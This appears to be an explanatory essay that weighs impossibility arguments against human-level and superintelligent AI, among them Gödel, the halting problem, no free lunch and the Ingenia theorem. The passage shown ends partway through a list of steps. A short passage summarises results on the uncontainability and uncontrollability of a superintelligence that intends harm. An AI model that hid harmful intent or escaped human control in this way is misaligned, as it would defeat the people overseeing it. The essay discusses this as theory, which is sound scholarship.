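# Impossibility arguments against human-level and superintelligent AI, and how evaluations can test them

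## What an impossibility claim about AI says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or planning a journey. Researchers have argued about how far it can go since it began. Some scientists and philosophers hold that no machine can ever match the human mind, or that none can surpass it. Some developers and researchers hold that machines have already matched it, or very nearly. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

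### The terms

Human-level AI is AI that performs as well as a stated human comparison group on a stated range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or humanity collectively, across most cognitive tasks. An impossibility claim is a claim that no system, or no system in a named class, can have a particular capability. An achievement claim is a claim that an existing system has reached human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence.

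All of these definitions are based on performance, but some papers define intelligence differently. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define it as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that standard, a rat is intelligent, but a chess program may not be. The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, treat intelligence as the product of a very large number of computations, and accept two systems as equally intelligent only if they carry out computation of similar complexity at a similar rate. A machine that did everything a person does with far less computation would count as human-level AI under the performance definition but not under theirs.

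The choice of comparison matters just as much. Stiefel and Coggan estimate that a superintelligence would draw about 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts if it has to outdo eight billion people together, and 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts if it has to outdo one person. They assume the same hardware in both cases, so the eight-billion-fold difference comes entirely from how "superintelligence" is defined.

### Four strengths of claim

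Impossibility claims also differ in strength. Something may be logically or mathematically impossible, like a largest prime number, or physically impossible, like a particle with mass travelling faster than light, which would violate relativity. A weaker claim is that something is impossible with a named technology or by a given date, in which case it may still be possible with another technology or later.

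Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a mathematical argument that no mathematical model, and therefore no computer program, can reproduce human intelligence. Roli and colleagues come closest to a claim about natural law. According to Stiefel and Coggan, they hold that only living organisms can have agency, so no non-biological system can reach a high level of cognition. Stiefel and Coggan reject that view. They deny that superintelligence is impossible in principle and direct their own argument at present-day semiconductor computing. On timing, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who expects the changes that lead to massive superhuman intelligence to "take time" but names no year. Other sceptics in the survey put such intelligence centuries or millennia away.

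A stronger impossibility claim implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If human-level AI is mathematically impossible, no one will ever build it on any chip. But the limits of today's chips would not show that it is mathematically impossible. Different evidence also refutes different claims. A working system that arrives early refutes a claim about dates, but even a superintelligence built from something other than semiconductors would not refute a claim about semiconductors.

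In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) similarly divides impossible things in physics into those the laws of nature forbid, those possible in theory but not in practice, and those not possible yet. Her example of practical impossibility is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would fail to register one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. She is wary even of claims that the laws of nature forbid something, because a proof concerns mathematical objects and somebody still has to connect those objects with real ones. As she puts it, "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". For example, the Coleman–Mandula theorem, a result about which symmetries a physical theory can have, contained a loophole that gave rise to the field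 of supersymmetry.

Hossenfelder concludes that nobody can ever know that an impossibility is fundamental. This seems right about certainty, but it doesn't help us tell good impossibility claims from bad ones. The conservation of energy and an estimate of next decade's chips are both uncertain in her sense, but the conservation of energy clearly deserves more confidence.

### The common form

Most of the arguments share one skeleton.

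1. *Limit*: no system of class C can do X, or have as much of X as a certain amount.
2. *Requirement premise*: intelligence at the stated level needs X, or needs that amount of it.
3. *Class*: the machines in question all belong to C.
4. *Conclusion*: none of those machines can reach the stated level.

The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The limit is often a textbook result and hard to fault. The requirement premise, which states what intelligence needs, is usually the weakest part of the argument, and authors tend to spend the fewest pages on it.

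No-go theorems in physics have the same structure. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption must be given up. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) tells readers to examine both the assumptions and the theoretical framework before drawing conclusions from the result.

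*Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) uses Bell's inequalities to distinguish a constraint from a no-go theorem. The inequalities limit how strongly the results of distant measurements can agree in any locally causal account, meaning one without instantaneous influence at a distance. Alone, they forbid nothing about the world. They become a no-go theorem when someone asks whether a locally causal description of nature could recover the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics. If the question is instead which classical devices engineers can build to imitate quantum statistics, some of the famous no-go theorems lose their force, though nobody has found an error in them. Similarly, a limit on computation or energy forbids nothing about AI until it is combined with a requirement premise.

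Perpetual motion is a case where the argument works. The limit is the conservation of energy. When a machine completes a full cycle and returns to its starting state, the work it has delivered equals the net energy it took in. The requirement premise is that a perpetual motion machine must deliver work with no energy coming in, which is true by definition. The class is every machine, since no known arrangement of parts escapes conservation. A perpetual motion machine is therefore impossible unless energy conservation fails. A clock that winds itself from daily changes in temperature may run untouched for years, but it is not a counterexample because it draws energy from the air.

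The argument failed for powered flight, though the original texts are more careful than their reputation suggests. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb set out his doubts in "Is the Airship Coming?", published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He returned to them in "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", which TodayInSci dates to 22 October 1903 and which he later collected in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after that date.

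Newcomb's limit was a scaling law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times heavier but gives it only four times the wing area, so each doubling halves the wing area supporting each unit of weight. A device that fits in a watch case might carry a button around a room, but after enough doublings it would fall. The law is correct, but applying it to human flight requires the premise that a machine able to carry a man is an enlarged copy of one able to carry a button.

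Alexander Graham Bell had already denied this. He pointed out that a designer could change the model as the size increased, in effect adding more small machines. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and restricted his law to machines built on the same model. He then joked about harnessing hummingbirds, asked how anyone would combine their forces, and drew a conclusion that his law, once restricted, no longer supported.

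His other requirements were also mistaken. In 1901 he asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights instead stretched cotton over a wooden frame. He expected a flying machine to fall "like a wounded bird" when its engine stopped, but a machine with fixed wings can glide. *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright's address of the same year, available from HackerNoon, describes gliding from the tops of sand hills and laying the operator flat to save half a horsepower in air resistance. Wright said that an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in 1893, and that the remaining problem was how to balance and steer.

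Newcomb denied that any combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would make flight possible, but he left room for a new force or a material a hundred times as strong as steel. His claim was about known technology rather than the laws of physics, and it was still wrong, because the Wrights used known substances, machinery and forces. He also relied on a rule of thumb that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors worked in vain unless they discover some new agency. On Hossenfelder's ladder, such a history of failure supports at most a claim of "not yet".

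Newcomb's examples of real impossibility were squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving them unsolvable. He didn't mention that the proofs apply only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A geometer who may put two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle. So even a mathematical proof of impossibility applies only to a particular class of tools, and the problem may still be solvable with others.

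### Three checks

Three questions expose most weak requirement premises before any technical work begins.

*Would the argument also rule out human intelligence?* Brains are physical systems, and Stiefel and Coggan put the power draw of one at about 12 watts. An argument that human-level intelligence is impossible because of a limit on all physical systems must therefore have a false premise. Its author can fairly answer that the limit doesn't apply to brains, perhaps because a brain is not a digital computer, but the argument then depends entirely on that difference, which needs its own evidence. The check is less useful for arguments about superintelligence, which has no known living example. Humanity as a group comes closest, but it counts only against arguments that cap intelligence at the level of one person.

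An impossibility argument can easily confuse matching the brain's performance with copying the brain. Newcomb made a similar mistake about flight. He did consider fixed planes, but he kept comparing machines with birds, and he counted it against every motor that none could expand, contract and respond as muscle does. An aeroplane doesn't need such a motor, because a propeller supplies the thrust and the wings stay still. In AI, the equivalent mistake is to assume that thinking takes as much computation as simulating brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not reproduce the brain's structure, but they argue that it must still carry out the same amount of computation. This second claim is their requirement premise, and it is the one to test.

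One way to check an impossibility argument is to replace "intelligent" with another word and see whether the argument still seems to work. This check comes from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published on 1 April. It offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. The paper does not name its targets, though most are easy to recognise.

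| Argument about size | Apparent counterpart about intelligence | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands how a body grows, so nobody can build anything larger | Nobody understands the brain, so nobody can build anything smarter | Building a large thing takes no theory of growth |
| "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so predictions about it are meaningless | Intelligence has no agreed measure | A machine can exceed people on every measure anyone picks |
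| People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so human size has no upper bound | Human thought has no upper bound | The lack of a bound does not make anyone larger today |
| Evolution taught people to fear large things, so the belief in large machines is false | Fear of AI is a leftover instinct | The origin of a belief does not settle its truth |
| A machine plus a human is always larger than the machine | People working with machines will always beat machines alone | The comparison was with a human alone |
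| No machine can be "larger than life" | No machine will truly understand | The word has changed its sense |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem together forbid it | Gödel's theorem, sometimes with quantum mechanics, forbids machine minds | The steps never connect |

The parody works because everyone knows that some machines, such as lorries, are larger than humans. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A defender of the original arguments may object that intelligence, unlike size, perhaps lacks a common measure, and that understanding perhaps matters in a way that being larger than life does not. This objection has some merit. The substitution shows that an argument's form alone cannot establish its conclusion, but it leaves open whether a premise specific to intelligence could. An argument about the energy that computation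 requires easily passes the check because replacing "intelligent" with "large" makes its premises nonsensical, though it may still be a bad argument for other reasons.

Another footnote in the parody is relevant to how strong an impossibility claim needs to be. Many of the academics who worry about very capable machines already accept that such machines are unlikely to come soon, but argue that distant or improbable events are worth preparing for. Answering them would therefore take one of the stronger claims, not just the claim that such machines won't come soon.

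### Impossibility results inside AI research

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than forty proven impossibility results in AI research. They trace most of them to a mismatch in size between the available means and the goal, and they sort all the results by five mechanisms.

Deductive results, such as Gödel's theorems and Turing's work on undecidable problems, concern what a formal system or program can establish with certainty. Indistinguishability results cover cases where different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data is enough to identify the cause. Inductive results show that finite experience fits too many models. Trade-off results show that several desirable properties cannot all hold together, as Arrow's theorem does for voting rules. Intractability results concern problems that a computer could solve in principle, but only with time or resources that grow too fast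 with the size of the problem. The results can also be divided by whether they concern formal, symbolic systems or systems that learn from data.

The survey also grades the evidence, and the grades vary. It lists Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, as unproven. It lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven, but subject to a question about what "superhuman" means.

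None of these results forbids machine intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy say at the outset that they assume intelligent behaviour to be computable, and many of the results that come from AI safety take a superintelligence for granted and ask what people could know about it or do with it. Most of them limit prediction, verification or control:

- *Uncontainability*: nobody can always recognise in advance that a superintelligent program intends harm.
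- *Unverifiability*: nobody can fully verify software or the behaviour of intelligent agents in general.
- *Unpredictability*: nobody can predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a smarter system will take, though rougher forecasts may succeed.
- *Unexplainability*: no explanation of certain decisions can be both perfectly accurate and comprehensible, if an explanation has to be a proof.

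These impossibility results rule out a guarantee of 100 per cent. An argument against AI based on one of them would also have to assume that intelligence needs such guarantees, and people manage without them. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the proof that humanity cannot keep control of a superior intelligence also applies to any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including a human being, and even to an agent's control over itself. They take this as a sign that researchers have not yet defined "control" precisely. They found most physical bounds on computation too loose or too specific to describe in detail.

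Some people complain that limits of this kind get too little public attention. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Tim Dettmers says that the debate often lacks a perspective based on "the physical reality of computation". An unsigned, AI-assisted summary, *Why Principled Impossibility Arguments Are Missing from AI Discourse*, asserts that engineers know of such limits but lack the platforms and incentives to state them. It offers no evidence about what engineers privately believe. The arguments themselves are not scarce, since Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy found enough impossibility claims to give them their own category.

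Their general reply to that category is that many people a generation ago would have called today's AI impossible. Newcomb rejected this kind of argument in 1901. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about something people had long sought and never found. He was right about the inference but wrong about flight, because he misjudged what a flying machine needed, and a list of past wonders would not have revealed that mistake.

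## Proofs from computability and learning theory

The most general arguments against machine intelligence use mathematical theorems to set a limit on what machines can do. Most of the theorems are beyond dispute, so whether the arguments succeed depends on their premises about what intelligence requires.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a general method for determining whether any given program, run on any given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

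1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always answers, and always correctly, whether p stops on x.
2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the text of a program p and asks H whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that it would not. If D runs for ever, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

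In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Printing a password is one such property. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if p stops on x. A method that could always determine whether a program prints the password would therefore solve the halting problem.

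In September 2026 RBC-Ukraine, citing the French outlet Futura, reported that the two theorems make an all-powerful digital mind impossible. The article argues that an AGI would still be a computing system, so it could not tell in advance whether an arbitrary problem has a solution, and that no AI could fully check another AI. It concludes that this refutes the technological singularity, which it describes as the idea that self-improving machines will eventually solve every problem.

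The argument holds for an all-powerful mind. It applies to superintelligence only if a superintelligence must answer every question of a certain kind without error, and few definitions require that. People can't do it either. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since 1742.

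A system can also be very capable without being perfect. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and engineers use such checkers on real software. They can also write a program in a restricted style that makes its good behaviour easy to prove. In a 1947 lecture, Turing granted that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but added that they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible. Some authors also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could certify a system as an AGI, but that is a limit on the people doing the testing.

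Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use this kind of result more carefully. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics, and they conclude that resolving open questions will stay hard for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans". They then examine three successes of automated methods: a theorem prover that resolved the Robbins problem about Boolean algebras, a solver that settled a conjecture about Pythagorean triples, and a language model that helped to improve a bound in combinatorics. In their view, each was a refined form of brute-force search, and each settled a statement that can be established by finding a single finite object.

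That describes the methods available up to 2024. The theorem doesn't limit machines to such statements any more than it limits people to them. If proof discovery is inherently difficult, no method will make all of mathematics routine, but a mathematician or a machine can still be far better than others at discovering proofs.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas (in 1961) and the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose (in books of 1989 and 1994) denied that people and machines are in the same position. Their argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any formal system F strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that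 it never proves both a statement and its denial, then F does not prove G, and G is therefore true. A consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency.

The argument against machine minds then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine could match a human mathematician exactly. Then some formal system F proves just those arithmetical statements that the mathematician could ever prove.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
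3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its sentence G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The argument is still in use. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) puts it first among the challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer.

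The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, disputes step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too, so the mathematician has no advantage yet. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a textbook system, but this F describes everything the mathematician could ever prove, and Gödel also showed that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician who was F could not prove it either. Confidence that F is consistent can't replace a proof, because it can be mistaken. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his system for arithmetic were sound, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

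Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their errors, so the argument should consider only the beliefs they hold to be unassailable after checking. In 1994 he also offered a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose that I am F. I trust my methods to yield only truths, so F yields only truths, and so does F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. F′ is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. But I worked that out from the supposition that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove its Gödel sentence. It can't, so I am not F.

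The philosopher David Chalmers found the flaw in 1995. A reasoner that is certain all its conclusions are true, and can reason about them, will run into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. It can resolve the contradiction by giving up that certainty while still supposing that it is a machine. This seems decisive against Penrose's newer argument, though Penrose did not accept it.

Even if the Lucas–Penrose argument worked, it would show only that no machine proves exactly what an idealised mathematician with unlimited time could prove. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that human thought may be computational in some sense, but not in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard model of a digital computer. No particular piece of mathematics could be evidence for the argument's conclusion, because for any statement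 a person can prove, there is a machine that can prove it too. The argument would therefore leave open how well a machine could do on any finite list of tasks.

### No free lunch

Present-day AI systems learn from examples, and learning theory sets its own limits on what can be learned that way. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by which of five claims the sceptic denies: that a computer could do the task at all, that it could do it in reasonable time, that a model could learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a model could represent it, or that the task is a computation in the first place. He finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about a stronger kind of impossibility.

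The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, show that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible rules. For example, a rule might give a yes or a no for each of the eight combinations of three on/off switches. A learner sees the correct answers for seven combinations and has to guess the eighth. If every possible rule is equally likely, then yes and no are equally likely for the eighth, whatever the other seven answers were. A learner that has found a perfect pattern in those seven answers will therefore be right half the time, as will one that tosses a coin or one that always bets against the pattern.

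The theorem's average is a poor guide to real problems because it includes every possible rule. Almost all of these rules are long tables of arbitrary answers with no pattern, and the theorem counts each one as heavily as a law of physics. The real world is much more regular. For instance, neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and an object remains the same object when it moves. Engineers built convolutional networks, a design for image recognition, around regularities like these. Such built-in expectations are called inductive biases, and a method with suitable ones will beat a method without them on the problems that arise in practice.

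Whether the world has enough regularity for induction to work is an empirical question. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites David Hume on this point and adds that to show that induction fails in our universe, one needs evidence about it. The brain is also a learner, and its average performance over all possible rules is no better than any other learner's. If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out AGI, it would therefore also rule out human intelligence.

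In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that learning is possible. Brcic and Yampolskiy include this result in their list of limits. But the problem involves data drawn from a continuum of real numbers, and the undecidability disappears for the finite strings of digits that computers store.

### The Ingenia theorem

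The most detailed attempt to prove that machine learning cannot reach human-level AI is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could have it in principle. But they deny that anyone could find the right program by training on data within a realistic time.

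Their case is about tractability. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists.

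The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data are free of error and bias, and she can use any machine-learning method, present or future, at no cost. She samples pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, in which s is a situation and b is something that a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the subset that would be human-like in situation s, so a random guess succeeds with probability |B(s)|/|B|. K is the length of the longest program that she can store. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A no longer than K such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the samples she happens to draw,

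Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

The required performance is very low, because δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If situations are 100 bits long and the power is n², it would be enough to beat random guessing by one case in ten thousand, in one training run out of ten thousand.

The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and samples of pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

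The reduction from one problem to the other has four steps.

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M train on the samples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the training and testing many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

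If a perfect program exists, M will find a program that beats the coin in at least some of the runs. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can beat the coin, so M can't return one that does. The procedure is therefore almost always right, and a fast M would make it a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem. The theorem has practical force only if no such method exists, an assumption written as NP ⊄ BPP. Guerzhoy notes that this assumption is widely believed but unproven.

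van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions. They hold that any AI system built in the next few decades is so unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, that claims of inevitable AGI are false. Such systems are "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. The authors apply this to language, reasoning and perception taken singly, since each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. Nor can engineers build a mind piece by piece, because if they could make the pieces and join them tractably, the whole would be tractable too.

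### Which distribution the proof covers

Guerzhoy accepts that the proof establishes something, but denies that it is about human behaviour. He objects that D stands for two different things. In Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of situations and human responses. In step 2 of the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The contradiction follows only if M can handle every such distribution, and the paper's appendix does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned only human behaviour would fail at step 2, and no contradiction would arise.

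So the theorem, as proved, is that no fast method can learn every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. To show how little of the proof concerns people, he replaces "human behaviour" with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, but the proof now seems to establish that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, although machines have done so since 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that takes one line of code.

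A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that come up. One example is deciding whether a set of points, some of them joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points share a colour. This problem is NP-hard, and 50 points have about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is joined. Four points that are all joined to each other need four colours, and a random drawing of 50 points contains about 3,600 such groups on average, out of 230,300 possible groups of four. A computer that checks the groups will almost always find one quickly and correctly report that three colours are not enough. The problem is still NP-hard because somebody could construct drawings that defeat every shortcut, but coin tosses almost never produce such drawings.

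Human behaviour is not a random drawing and may be hard to learn for reasons of its own, but hardness across a whole family of distributions doesn't imply that a particular member is hard. The length limit K raises a similar difficulty. In the "chance" case, only programs up to length k are sure to fail. If the engineer could return a longer program, it might do better than a coin flip in either case, and step 4 would be uninformative. So the proof covers an engineer with barely enough memory for the shortest adequate program, and leaves open how hard the task is for one with much more memory.

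van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy replies that they made her problem easier in those respects and harder in another, by letting D be almost anything, so it bounds nothing. They can say in their defence that D is not wholly arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this restriction. But it leaves in a great many distributions that look nothing like human conduct, including ones that are full of ungrammatical strings, and ones that a cryptographic hash function generates so that nobody can work backwards from output to rule.

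He then asks what a repaired proof would need and finds three barriers. The first is that no mathematical definition of human-like behaviour exists, and a proof cannot reduce a hard problem to learning from D without defining D.

One could try to avoid this by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For instance, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that no one can predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. The learning problem may become easy if the training data include the person's written working, and artificial if they don't, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. It is also unclear that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may only use well-known or nearly well-known ones, and code for those could be in the training data. Repairing the proof would require finding an unlearnable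 part of human behaviour that is of some interest in itself.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, the expectations a learner brings to its data. A learner with the right expectations can succeed where a blind search may be hopeless. In the parity problem, for example, a learner must work out from labelled examples whether a string of 100 bits has an odd or even number of 1s in a secret set of positions. Neural networks usually learn by many small corrections, but here a nearly correct set of positions predicts no better than a completely wrong one. *The subset parity learning problem* likens the feedback to a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. A method that expects a parity rule can treat the examples as simultaneous equations and solve them after little more than 100 examples. Nobody knows whether comparably good expectations exist for human behaviour,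 and no proof rules them out.

According to an early report of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented it in a talk as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers add such assumptions when they choose a design.

Hirahara and Nanashima observe in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard theory makes two worst-case demands: a learner must learn every function in a class, and must do so on every distribution of examples. In later work, they show that an efficient form of inductive inference is possible if NP problems are easy on average. Nobody has ruled out that NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. If so, the complexity assumption behind the Ingenia theorem would be true, yet efficient inductive inference would still be possible. Most cryptographers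 assume that some NP problems are hard on average, because codes need such problems. But that is a further assumption, and it still wouldn't show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Complexity theory is relevant, although *10 quick takes about AGI* comes close to dismissing it on the ground that it mostly concerns fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Encryption is a counterexample. It works because certain problems stay hard on ordinary instances, and superintelligence alone would not make these problems easy.

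The existence of human beings is a problem for the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that creating systems with human-like cognition is intrinsically intractable, because evolution created them. Guerzhoy puts this as a dilemma: if the task is intractable, then either P equals NP, so that intractable-looking problems have fast solutions after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Evolution had far more time than an engineer has, but the extra time makes little difference against exponential growth. Four billion years are about 10¹⁷ seconds, which is one second doubled 57 times, and even 10³⁰ organisms working in parallel would add only another hundred doublings. A better defence of the claim is that evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Children do learn from such samples, though, helped by an inherited inductive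 bias, and the theorem does not show that a machine could not have one.

The two sides still disagreed in 2026. Guerzhoy's critique appeared that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest again describe AI systems as decoys and state that such systems "cannot scale". That conclusion still needs a proof, or at least some evidence, that human behaviour is among the hard distributions.

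The theorem does count against the popular belief, held by some enthusiasts, that machine learning is bound to produce human-level AI because enough data and computing power will capture any behaviour. That belief relies on a universal learner, which doesn't exist if the complexity assumption holds. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But a developer who only expects to succeed, based on results so far, doesn't need a universal learner. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that an AI which seems very human-like has not faced a critical enough test. That inference would be fair if the theorem covered human behaviour, but it doesn't, so the reply only protects their conclusion from evidence.

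### Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier

M. M. Schlereth makes a stronger claim in a series of papers on what he calls the Infinite Choice Barrier, which he summarised in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, posted under the name ICBTheory in July 2025. He argues that general intelligence is impossible under certain "epistemic conditions", for three reasons: the results of Gödel, Turing and Rice limit what a system can decide; the signal breaks down beyond a certain level of uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy; and most real-world problems are incompressible.

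The appeal to Gödel, Turing and Rice depends on the same premise as the newspaper argument, that a general intelligence must decide everything. The appeal to entropy has a similar gap, because a person or machine can act sensibly without first removing all uncertainty.

The newer idea, incompressibility, is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself, since fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. ICBTheory claims that many problems involving social meaning and shifting context are incompressible like the coin tosses, and that no finite algorithm can learn them.

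He would have to show that these problems are incompressible, which is very hard to do mathematically. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit on how complex it can prove any particular string to be. A formal proof that some long record of human affairs has no shorter description is therefore out of reach. There is also everyday evidence that the problems are compressible. People predict one another's words and actions much better than chance, so there must be patterns in them, and anything with a pattern can be compressed.

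*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post that sets out the wider argument, acknowledges help from Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4 and the proof checker CoqProver. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, but not that those definitions describe intelligence, which is what readers of Schlereth's summary questioned. One asked, "How is your brain doing it then?" Another pointed out that an AGI need only do as well as people, not find the best solution to every problem, and that it could memorise the human answer where a problem really is incompressible.

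## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who has developed commercial AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody could ever obtain the mathematical model that a computer would have to run to simulate a human brain. They can still allow that a perfect simulation is possible in principle, and they don't need to show, as Schlereth did, that human affairs have no compact description. They made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate it and reply to critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

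The argument has five steps.

1. A computer runs algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are not ergodic (a term explained below), so records of their past do not represent their future.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of such a system, either by writing equations or by training a neural network.
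5. No computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

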